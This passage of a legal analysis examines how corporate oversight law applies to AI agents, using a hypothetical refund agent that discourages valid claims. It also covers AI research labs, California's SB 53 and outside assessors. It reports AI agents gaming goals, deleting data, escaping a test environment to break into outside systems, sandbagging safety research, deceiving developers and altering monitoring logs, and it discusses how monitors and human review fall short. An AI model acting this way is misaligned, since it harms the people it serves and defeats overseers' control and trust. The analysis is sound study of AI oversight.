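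In version 1 of the refund case, thousands of customers can lose money without anyone knowing. Neither the chief nor the directors knew, and the law cannot condemn an AI agent for what it knew because it is not a person.

A director's liability for oversight has always depended on the director's own state of mind, so a director can still be liable when no subordinate is guilty. But liability is harder to prove in that case, because guilty subordinates leave evidence, warn their superiors and sometimes testify against them.

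Shareholders may do better with the other kind of oversight claim, which requires them to show that the directors knowingly left the company without a reporting system. They don't need to prove that anyone knew about a particular tactic. In *Giuliano*, this claim survived against the directors when the red-flag claim failed. A claim about an agent might also survive if the agent handled a mission-critical legal risk and the board had never arranged to hear about it.

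### Harm that arrives before the report

The leading cases, such as those on Allis-Chalmers and AmerisourceBergen, mostly concern wrongdoing that lasted for years. At Walgreens, a change that took months was evidence of good faith. These companies had time to pass a report up to senior people and send an instruction back down.

The refund agent in the earlier example causes an extra 1,200 customers a day to give up on their refunds. If the audit committee reviewed the company's agents every 90 days, 108,000 more customers could give up between reviews. At $20 a refund, those customers would lose $2.16 million.

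Allen's test of a "sustained or systematic failure" applies to the directors' oversight, which can't be measured by counting how many times the agent misbehaved. If the directors were careless at one meeting, that is a single lapse in oversight, however many customers the agent turned away afterwards.

Faster detection is a good answer in the refund case. The retailer's software can stop the agent when the daily rate of abandoned requests passes 5%, without waiting for a person to read a report. The directors are responsible for ensuring that such stops exist where they matter, and they can do this at quarterly meetings. Someone also has to decide what happens to customers while the agent is off.

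The reply fails for an act as fast as the deletion at PocketOS, which only limits set beforehand could have prevented. Delaware law does little to require such limits, because its duty of oversight is mainly about reporting. A company could therefore meet that standard by reporting well on actions that nobody could have stopped in time.

### One error in every copy

Copies of one AI model can all make the same mistake, while employees make different ones. Kolt cites earlier work on AI loyalty that identifies the ease of copying AI agents as a salient difference between them and human agents. The table compares 200 clerks who share the refund work equally with one AI agent that does all of it. Each clerk and the agent have an independent 5% chance of adopting the improper tactic, and any who adopt it use it on every request they handle.

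| | 200 clerks | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of requests affected | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that no request is affected | About 1 in 29,000 | 95% |
| Chance that every request is affected | Practically zero | 5% |

The average harm is the same, but the clerks cause a small, steady problem, while the agent causes either no problem or a very large one. A manager can also compare clerks with one another and notice the ten or so who refuse unusually many claims. Copies of an agent all behave alike, so comparing them with one another won't expose a problem, and the retailer needs to compare them with staff or a different model.

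The same problem extends beyond one company. If 50 retailers use the same model with similar instructions, they may all discourage customers in the same way, and each will find that its abandonment rate is normal for the industry. Delaware law gives a board little reason to look into this. Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026) reports that in *Marchner v. B. Riley*, the Court of Chancery explained that directors must oversee their own company's compliance, not detect wrongdoing at outside entities. A board therefore probably has no duty to monitor what the model does for other retailers, but it would still have to oversee what an agent does in its own refund department, even if another company built the model.

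Identical copies do have an advantage, because a shared error is easier to find and correct. If ten of the 200 clerks use the tactic, an auditor who examines the work of 20 clerks chosen at random has about a one in three chance of missing all ten, and would almost never find every one. If the agent uses the tactic on every request, any sample of its work will reveal it.

One change can then correct all the copies. Walgreens solved its problem with insulin pens by changing its software, whereas a company that depended on thousands of separate habits would have had to change each one. But one change can also introduce an error in every copy, so the retailer should try it on a small share of requests first. The advantage is smaller if the tactic is rare or depends on unusual circumstances, because a sample may not include it.

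### How well can people review an agent's work?

Most of these replies assume that a person will review something, such as an alert, a sample or a daily count. The 97% approval rate for single actions in Claude Code doesn't measure how well people review what they are shown.

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 requests, ten of them improper, and rejects 30. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 include all ten improper requests or none of them. To measure how well its reviewers catch improper requests, a company has to plant some and count how many the reviewers reject.

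Kolt doubts that human review is enough on its own. He quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of having people monitor systems designed to outperform them. He adds that some work, such as business decisions in an online shop, is hard for anyone to judge. An agent's written reasoning may not help, because it can run to thousands of words per action and may not accurately describe how the agent reached its decision.

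The challenge is real when a decision requires more skill than the reviewer has. It is much less serious for the refund agent, whose repeated demands are easy to recognise but hard to find among 40,000 requests. A second AI model can help with the search, though Kolt warns that people may then trust the whole system too much.

Expertise and time don't guarantee a clear answer either. At the Meta trial, Richards could identify weaknesses in the privacy programme but could not say whether the company had broken its agreement with the FTC. A director who spends ten minutes reading a summary will often be less certain. This supports asking reviewers narrow, factual questions and having a lawyer judge whether a practice is lawful.

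Coleman and colleagues recommend that directors know enough about AI to recognise red flags and question what management tells them. They compare two sets of board minutes. One records only that the chief technology officer gave an update and that the board took no action, which they think offers no protection. The other records that directors asked about a backlog in testing an underwriting model, requested written answers within 30 days and scheduled a follow-up. The second is clearly better evidence of good faith, but it doesn't show that the directors would have understood the answers, and a company could learn to produce such minutes without improving its oversight.

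### What a company can learn from an agent but not from an employee

Kolt also argues that AI agents are in some ways easier to oversee than people. An agent can automatically keep a detailed record of what it does. Its developers can read its intermediate reasoning, and they know how they built it and what data they trained it on, which no employer knows about a person. Researchers can also run experiments on agents that would be impossible with people. In one study, they built deceptive agents to test whether safety measures worked on them.

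The retailer could use this to investigate the refund tactic by running 10,000 old requests through the agent twice in a simulated refund system, once with the original goal and once with an added statement that abandoned requests don't count as savings. If the agent demanded a second document in 8% of cases with the original goal and 1% with the added statement, the retailer would have good evidence that the wording of the goal was causing the problem. It couldn't run the same experiment on a clerk, because the clerk would remember the first round and wonder why it was being repeated.

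The experiment would show how often the agent asked for documents but not how many people would give up, because past customers can't respond to new demands. An agent's output can also vary between runs, and the developer may have replaced the model since the refund requests came in. The agent may also detect that the setting is artificial and behave differently. A deployer usually knows far less than the developer about how the model works, so some of the advantages Kolt lists belong to the developer, which is not in charge of the refunds.

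Still, a retailer that logs and tests its agent can know more about how the agent handles refunds than most managers know about their staff. This knowledge makes up for much of what is lost when nobody is there to object or confess, but it depends on someone running the tests and doesn't restore the deterrents.

Delaware law gives directors a mixed incentive to ask for reports. Not knowing about a violation is usually safer for them than knowing and doing nothing, so a board that cared only about lawsuits might prefer not to know. The 2026 Boeing ruling makes that a poor strategy. The shareholders argued that nearly every manufacturing update to Boeing's board was a red flag the directors ignored, but Vice Chancellor Zurn refused to treat the "volume and depth" of the company's reporting as evidence of disloyalty. The directors won this motion to dismiss after years of hearing about safety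 at every meeting, having lost an earlier one when they had heard almost nothing about it.

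## How do the doctrines apply to an AI company whose agents do its research?

A company that uses AI agents to build its next model has the same duty of oversight as any other Delaware corporation. Losing control of those agents is probably a mission-critical risk for it, although no court has said so. Its directors would be most exposed to liability if someone warned them that a design choice would stop people from monitoring the agents, and they went ahead anyway.

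The stakes are higher than at a retailer, because an agent that helps train a model can affect how later agents behave, including the ones that check its work. The company also has fewer excuses, because it both develops and deploys its agents and so can see training data and internal reasoning that a retailer can't.

### How much of the research agents do

In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. AI worked with people on more than 90% of the research. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

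Anthropic's own models estimated the 26%, so Claude was judging its own share of the work. They made the ratings for Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, using a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. "Led" doesn't mean that Claude worked alone, since no part of the measured work was fully autonomous. The rise over five months is probably more informative than any single month's figure.

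Claude also writes most of the company's code. Its share of merged code was over 80% in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and a "large majority" in the August risk report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that the share was over 90% in September and that the code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who spent eight hours reviewing one day of a colleague's code would have less than 11 minutes for as much code as an engineer contributed per day in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the real gain in productivity, but a person or a machine still has to check them.

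### What people still approve

Anthropic's engineers "supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method". They still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

One project shows that they may need to do little else. Researchers chose an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rules. A group of agents designed every experiment. Two people working for about a week had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. As with the refund target, the agents scored very well on the approved measure without quite achieving what people wanted.

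Much of the checking is automated too. A Claude reviewer reads each proposed code change before it goes in. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

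Software also screens every action the agents take on the internal platform. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 actions. Like the approval rates in Claude Code, this count doesn't measure how many improper actions got through.

### The argument that boards are already exposed

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post from March 2026, argues that some boards already risk liability for AI capable of *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system changes the way it improves itself. The post applies the term only where later versions keep the changes, each round makes the system better at the next, and people have limited control over the process. The company doesn't have to be an AI developer. A logistics firm's routing agent that rewrites its own scheduling code overnight might meet all three conditions.

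A system that trains on its own output can gradually drift away from what people want. Small errors can accumulate, and a faulty or malicious instruction can shift the system's goal a little in each round.

The legal argument starts from *Marchand*, which required Blue Bell's board to have a way to learn about food safety. If all of a company's products depend on a self-improving system, one failure can affect them all at once, so keeping that system safe and under control would be central to the company, however many products it sold. This is convincing for an AI developer, which builds most of its products on a few models. The post only calls the risk a "plausible candidate" for mission-critical treatment, because *Marchand* involved immediate physical danger and established regulation, and Delaware courts haven't automatically extended that treatment to software.

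The post blames poor oversight on people's design choices and rejects the excuse that these systems are too complex to oversee. A company might turn off tamper-proof logs to make a system faster, let the system change itself without human approval, or let a model deploy its own code without a second check. Thorough monitoring costs money and needs scarce experts, so a company that goes without it has made an economic decision. The post concludes that such a failure of governance is deliberate, which makes bad faith easier to argue.

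That conclusion attributes the company's choices to its directors too quickly. An engineer who turns off a log has acted deliberately, but the board may never have heard of the log. Directors who did hear of it may have honestly believed that cheaper monitoring was good enough, and Allen left the level of detail to their judgment. Saving money is a motive for weak oversight, but it doesn't show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty.

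The post ends with a narrower and much stronger claim, that the directors most at risk are those who were specifically advised that a design would make the system impossible to monitor and approved it without demanding adequate controls. A shareholder could then point to the warning, evidence that the directors understood it, and their decision to go ahead. Officers are at risk too. If a chief technology officer learns that a system has begun to erase its own logs and doesn't tell the board, the ruling on McDonald's officers would apply.

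According to the post, no court had held that self-improving AI is mission critical, and nobody had brought such a case. The best-known guidance on controls, a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary. Courts defer to a board's choice among reasonable systems, so lacking one particular control, such as an approval gate, would not by itself make a board liable.

As the post acknowledges, the argument also implies that a board has a bad-faith problem only if it learned of the risk and did nothing. A board that never learned of it has only a governance problem. This puts the company's general counsel in a difficult position if the directors would rather not be told, because an officer has to report serious problems upward.

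Anthropic's agents write most of the code that goes into building later models, and the work is speeding up. But by the company's account, people still supervise all of the research, and *When AI builds itself* states that AI can't yet design its own successor without them. A company that screens its agents' actions and publishes the results also has a reporting system of some kind, so a claim that its directors had "utterly failed" to set one up would be weak. The condition to watch is human control, which could become nominal without anyone deciding to remove it if the amount of work grows faster than people's ability to review it.

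### What California's SB 53 adds

Because SolarWinds' directors won a case about business risk, the Stanford post advises company lawyers to present control of self-improving AI to the board as a matter of safety and legal compliance. However, only a law can turn a business risk into a legal one, regardless of how lawyers present it. California has such a law for the largest models.

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Stanford post, their developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

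For research agents, internal use matters most, because an unreleased model can do months of work before any customer sees it. According to the post, the law covers experiments in self-improvement from the start. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

Suppose research agents found a way to alter the logs that the monitoring software reads. Under Delaware law alone, a shareholder would struggle to name a statute that the company had broken. But the company might have violated SB 53 if it had left this risk out of its framework or reports, and directors who knew about the omission couldn't easily defend it as a business judgment.

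The law leaves developers to choose most of their own controls, and many failures by research agents would fall outside its definition of an incident. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Whether an episode like that counted as an incident would depend on proof of deception and of a much greater catastrophic risk. The Stanford post adds that a shareholder could use a failure to file a report as one piece of evidence of bad faith, but that the failure is not bad faith in itself. The law adds nothing for companies with smaller models, so a claim there would have to rest on what the directors knew.

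### How OpenAI responded to a warning

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

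This looks like the "tangible reaction" that Glasscock wanted from AmerisourceBergen's directors. The tests gave a clear signal, someone with responsibility understood it, and the company gave up a product launch. A Delaware court would probably have accepted much less, such as releasing the model with some extra monitoring.

When a company's agents do its research, shelving a model's release addresses only part of the risk. It keeps the model away from customers but doesn't by itself stop the company's staff from using it, and an agent that oversteps its tasks may do more lasting damage inside the laboratory than in a customer's office. A board told that a release has been shelved should ask where the model is still running and what it is allowed to change.

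### Assessors who work inside the company

OpenAI's warning came from its own tests. Both companies have since arranged outside reviews as well, which give their boards a source of information that neither management nor an agent writes.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and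 Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no shares in the company under review. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

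METR's first big report under these arrangements shows what such a channel can reveal. After studying about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described its research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic described a figure above two as plausible, and METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

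A company's safety policy may attach consequences to crossing a threshold, so even the small difference between 1.97 and 2 can matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

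Public visibility is the weak point. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and described in general terms what was missing.

Redactions harm shareholders much more than the board. Directors can ask to see the full evidence, but a shareholder trying to show what the directors knew may have only the public version. A company could therefore be well informed about its agents and still be hard to sue over them.

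Directors may also be able to rely on an assessor in a way they can't rely on an agent. METR is a legal person with relevant expertise, so section 141(e) could cover a report it presented to the company, but only on matters METR had examined. Directors couldn't treat an estimate of how fast research is moving as assurance that agents did the research properly.

Even an outside assessor can depend on agents indirectly. If it used the 26% figure, for example, it would be relying on ratings that Claude produced. An assessor should therefore be able to collect some of its own data and choose which of the agents' actions to examine. If the agreed scope ruled this out, outside assessment would lose much of its benefit.

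### Who could sue if the board failed?

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. The directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the public benefit named in its charter. This sounds as though it should give the public a claim, but section 365 of the Delaware Code provides that directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in that benefit. These are the main possibilities:

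| Who might sue | What the claim would be about | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A shareholder, on the company's behalf | Failure of oversight | Proving bad faith |
| Shareholders who together hold enough shares | Failure to balance profit against the public benefit | Courts accept almost any informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest |
| Investors who lost money | Misleading statements about AI | Proving that the statements were false or misleading, and that they mattered |
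| People whom a product harmed | Negligence or a defective product | Proving that the product caused the harm |
| State authorities | Breach of SB 53 or, for OpenAI's nonprofit parent, of charity law | Getting evidence from inside the company |

For the balancing claim, section 367 requires the suing shareholders to hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed on a stock exchange. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a slide presentation for a conference in Hamburg, the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% is worth around $130 billion. On those figures, 2% would be worth about $10 billion, so hardly anyone except the largest investors could sue while OpenAI was private. Anthropic was planning to list its shares in November 2026, and a listing would open the claim to far more people.

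An ordinary oversight claim has no such minimum, and the charter doesn't change the need to prove bad faith. The charter probably does more to help a cautious board than to expose a careless one to liability. Directors can cite the public benefit as a reason for shelving a profitable model. If they release it instead, they can argue that they weighed the benefit and decided otherwise.

People harmed by a product can sue the company without owning shares or proving what the directors knew. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that their lawsuits could strengthen oversight claims, because if a court finds a product's design dangerous, the board can't dismiss that finding as an ordinary business risk. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user, and ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. In *Raine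 v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs allege that the company overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so it could launch ahead of a competitor. If that is true, the request was the kind of warning that matters in an oversight case.

This route works less well for research agents. If an agent made a subtle mistake in training, the harm might appear only in a later model, and a victim would find it very hard to trace the harm back to the mistake.

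The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are independent of investors, can act without going to court. They elect a growing number of the company's directors, up to three of five. If they lost confidence in a director, they could choose someone else without having to prove bad faith. Their power has never been seriously tested, and a large enough majority of stockholders can restructure or dissolve the trust without the trustees' consent.

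## Would a stricter standard or direct regulation work better?

A stricter standard or direct regulation would work better for most harms, but each rule would achieve something different. A standard of reasonable care would cover overseers whom Delaware's bad-faith threshold excuses, although any money they paid would go to the company or the state. Making the company itself liable would help the people an agent harms, regardless of what anyone at the company knew. Regulators can order a company to limit an agent before it starts work, but only to prevent harms they have anticipated.

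| Rule | What someone has to prove | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's duty of oversight | A director or officer knowingly failed to oversee | The director or officer | The company |
| Reasonable care in delegating | A director or officer was careless | The director or officer | The company, or the state if a regulator wins a penalty |
| Responsible-officer liability | An officer could have prevented a violation and did not | The officer, through a fine or prison | The public, through deterrence |
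| Company liability | The company wrongfully harmed someone | The company | The people harmed |
| Direct regulation | The company broke a specific rule | The company | The public, since fines usually go to the state |

### Answering for a delegate

Section 190 of Australia's Corporations Act sets a stricter default than Delaware law. If directors delegate a power, each of them is responsible for how the delegate uses it, as if the directors had used it themselves. To avoid this responsibility, a director must show that they believed "at all times", on reasonable grounds, that the delegate would use the power as the law requires of directors. They must also have believed, honestly and on reasonable grounds, that the delegate was reliable and competent, after making inquiries if the circumstances called for them.

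According to Byrne, lawmakers added the section in 1999 to help officers by relieving them of responsibility for delegates in some circumstances.

In a 2024 legal opinion published by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, Hodge and Tame list factors that may decide whether a director's trust in a delegate was reasonable. The task has to be one that a director can properly leave to someone else, and a riskier task calls for more care. Other factors are what the director did to check the delegate and whether anything, such as a departure from the usual procedure, should have prompted questions. Directors don't have to get involved in operations, but those who "set and forget" a delegation may lose the defence.

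The words "at all times" suit AI agents well, because a test before launch would not be enough. A director who has good grounds for trusting an agent in January may have none by June if the developer has replaced the model or complaints have doubled.

But the section doesn't extend to the agent. Directors may delegate a power to an employee or "any other person", and software is not a person. So the retailer's board would delegate refunds to the operations chief, who would then use the agent. Hodge and Tame point out that section 190 doesn't apply when an executive passes work on. The chief would instead owe the ordinary Australian duty of care and diligence, which depends on what a reasonable person in that job would have done.

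A legislature could extend the test to that last step. A person who gave work to an AI agent would answer for what it did, unless they had reasonable grounds throughout to trust it with that work. Test results on the retailer's own refund rules and a daily count of abandoned requests would be good grounds, but the agent's own assurances would not. Hodge and Tame warn that a suspicious director may not be able to rely on assurances from senior managers who may be implicated, and the same problem arises when an agent reports on its own work.

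### Choosing, defining and reviewing

American trust law has a similar rule that is easier to turn into a checklist. A trustee manages property for other people and often hires someone to invest it. Under section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most US states have adopted in some form, the trustee must use reasonable care in choosing that person, setting the scope and terms of the work, and reviewing it periodically. A trustee who does so is not liable for what the hired person does.

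Under this standard, the refund chief would have to test the agent before choosing it, write a mandate with limits, and check the results. The chief did none of the checking and wrote a goal with one vague limit, so would probably fail the standard. The standard would also protect a careful chief whose agent did something that no sensible test or review would have revealed.

If reviews must happen "periodically", the interval should depend on how much harm the agent could do before the next one. A trustee might reasonably review an investment manager every quarter, but reviews of the refund agent should be days apart at most.

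Trust law also gives the beneficiaries someone else to sue. The person the trustee hires owes the trust a duty of reasonable care, so the beneficiaries may still recover something when the trustee is blameless. An AI agent owes no duty and has no money, so a legislature that copied the trust rule for AI agents would have to make someone else liable. The obvious candidate is the company that uses the agent.

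Australian practice is already close to the trust rule. In *Director Reliance on Management*, published after the Star casino judgment, the law firm Cornwalls advised directors to define delegations clearly, approve them formally, document them, and verify management's information when they notice warning signs or inconsistencies.

### Officers who should have known

Some American statutes go further and punish officers for violations they didn't know about. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. The trial court had fined him $250 after rodents contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had left sanitation to subordinates he considered dependable, but he knew that inspectors had found similar problems in Philadelphia.

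Prosecutors didn't have to prove that Park intended or knew of the violation. Under this *responsible corporate officer* doctrine, they have to show that an officer's position gave them the authority to prevent or correct a violation and that they failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent it has a defence.

The penalties can be much heavier than Park's. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. They had not known the eggs were contaminated, but the trial judge found that they knew or should have known of the risks from unsanitary conditions at the company.

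The doctrine mainly covers food, drugs and environmental protection, where a violation can hurt many people who cannot protect themselves. A prosecutor probably couldn't use it against the refund chief. It would more naturally fit a case where an agent altered patients' test results, though each statute defines its own offences.

Australia uses a milder version for paperwork. Under section 188 of the Corporations Act, a company secretary personally breaches the law if the company fails to meet certain duties, such as lodging its annual report, unless the secretary took reasonable steps to prevent the failure. This is fair because the duties are few and specific, and the secretary can control whether the company meets them. A duty to ensure that staff can switch off an AI agent would be specific enough for this kind of personal liability, but a duty to "supervise AI agents properly" would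 be too vague.

### Liability without a guilty person

These rules are all for judging an individual overseer. A customer who has lost money usually cares more about whether the company will pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer who hadn't proved that any employee was at fault.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. According to another page of the website, customers could not apply after travelling. Relying on the chatbot's answer, Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the discount within days. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used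 "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

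Rivers judged the airline's care as a whole, without asking which manager had approved the chatbot or what that manager knew. This was therefore still liability for carelessness, not strict liability, which requires no fault. His decision is only a small-claims ruling from one Canadian province, and Air Canada offered very little evidence. But a court would have even less difficulty with an AI agent that handles refunds, because the retailer has given it power over the customer's money.

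*Mobley v. Workday* (2024) extends outsiders' claims to the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. A federal judge in California let his claim proceed on the theory that Workday the company, not its software, was the employers' legal agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling did not decide whether the tools had discriminated.

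Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, reviews these and similar cases and finds that courts look at how the organisation acted, such as how it designed, controlled and warned about the system, rather than whether the AI itself did wrong. He concludes that existing law is broadly adequate for now, but notes that *Mobley* rests on anti-discrimination statutes and may not extend to other fields.

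In all his cases, somebody noticed a harm, blamed a company and sued, so they may make the law look more adequate than it is. A customer who gives up after the second request for a receipt may never realise that the retailer's agent treats thousands of people the same way.

### Should the company pay even when everyone was careful?

An employer usually pays for an employee's wrongs at work even if it chose and supervised the employee well. If a clerk cheated customers out of refunds, the retailer would have to compensate them. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that the law should treat some algorithms as a company's employees for this purpose. The retailer would then be liable for the agent's wrongs as it is for the clerk's, so it couldn't reduce its liability by replacing people with software.

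But the clerk has to do something wrong first, usually by acting carelessly or dishonestly. Petrin points out that a court would struggle to decide whether an AI agent had done wrong in this way, or had acted within the scope of its "employment". He sees a case for the idea only where no person or company was at fault in the ordinary way. Such gaps are probably rare, because most harm results from a failure in design, testing, warning or supervision.

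Strict liability would avoid the question of fault, so a victim would have less to prove and nobody would have to trace the harm to an individual. Petrin notes renewed interest in it for AI from authors including Leo Strine, the former Delaware chief justice who wrote the Blue Bell ruling. Petrin accepts that strict liability may suit some narrow uses, but he thinks it unsuitable as a general rule because the risks of AI vary so much between uses. An agent that drafts product descriptions doesn't need the same rule as one that controls a truck.

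The European Union has adopted a limited form of strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. It would therefore not help the refund customers or PocketOS, whose lost data was commercial.

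A company held liable may not have the money to pay, because a small firm can use an agent powerful enough to cause losses far beyond its assets. Compulsory insurance or minimum capital, as in Delaware's draft bill for companies run by agents, would help.

### Offences that require intent

The hardest gap to close is in laws that punish only intentional or knowing acts. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a poorly secured test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, reports law professor Paul Ohm's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Ohm agreed that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but explained that the main federal hacking statute requires a person to access a computer "intentionally". Intent is hard to prove if an agent breaks in and nobody meant it to.

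One answer is to combine what different people knew. Petrin describes how some US courts have accepted "collective scienter", which treats the combined knowledge of several employees as the company's. Suppose one of the retailer's engineers knew that the agent often asked for documents twice, a customer service manager knew that people with valid claims were giving up, and a lawyer knew that consumer law prohibited the practice. None of them knew that the company was breaking the law, but a court that accepts collective scienter could treat the company as knowing all three facts.

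This would help in a large company where information is scattered, but not where the only record of the tactic was in a log that nobody had read. A legislature could deal with that case by creating a separate offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an agent from breaking in. That offence would punish the company for its poor precautions without treating it as if it had intended the attack.

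### Limits required beforehand

Liability applies after the harm, so it can only encourage a company to take precautions. A regulator can require them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did for stockbrokers when it adopted the market access rule in 2010. Under the rule, a broker that sends orders to an exchange must have systems that automatically block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. The broker must keep those systems under its direct control and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

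The first case under the rule involved Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, old code on one of its servers started sending orders it shouldn't have. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Before trading opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. In 2013 the firm agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

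A duty to respond to red flags would have been nearly useless once trading began, but an automatic limit on total orders could have stopped the losses within minutes. The same is true of the deletion at PocketOS, so requiring automatic limits would fill an important gap in Delaware's duty of oversight.

Direct regulation works for trading partly because the danger shows in the size and number of orders. The refund agent's tactic involves no large payment, so a spending cap would not have stopped it. A regulator could limit repeated requests for documents, but would probably think of this only after some company had abused them. By then an agent might have found another way to discourage customers.

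The EU AI Act relies more on people. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

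The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and access to essential public services, but not retail refunds, so neither article would have applied to the refund agent. Even for a hiring agent, six months of logs may not be enough, since a lawsuit can begin long after the decision it concerns.

The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026, is specifically for agents. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before using it, decide which actions need a person's approval, and check over time that the approvals still work. The last step addresses the problem of people approving by reflex. Of the three, this framework fits the refund agent best because it doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses. But it is voluntary, so a retailer would face no penalty just for ignoring it, though companies remain legally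 responsible for what their agents do.

### "The agent did it on its own"

Some lawmakers have instead ruled out one defense. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was at fault.

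The change is smaller than it sounds. The retailer couldn't defend itself in a Californian court just by saying that its agent had invented the tactic. But it could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the tactic, which often amounts to the same argument. The foreseeability defense would be weak here, because refusing valid claims is an obvious way to cut refund costs.

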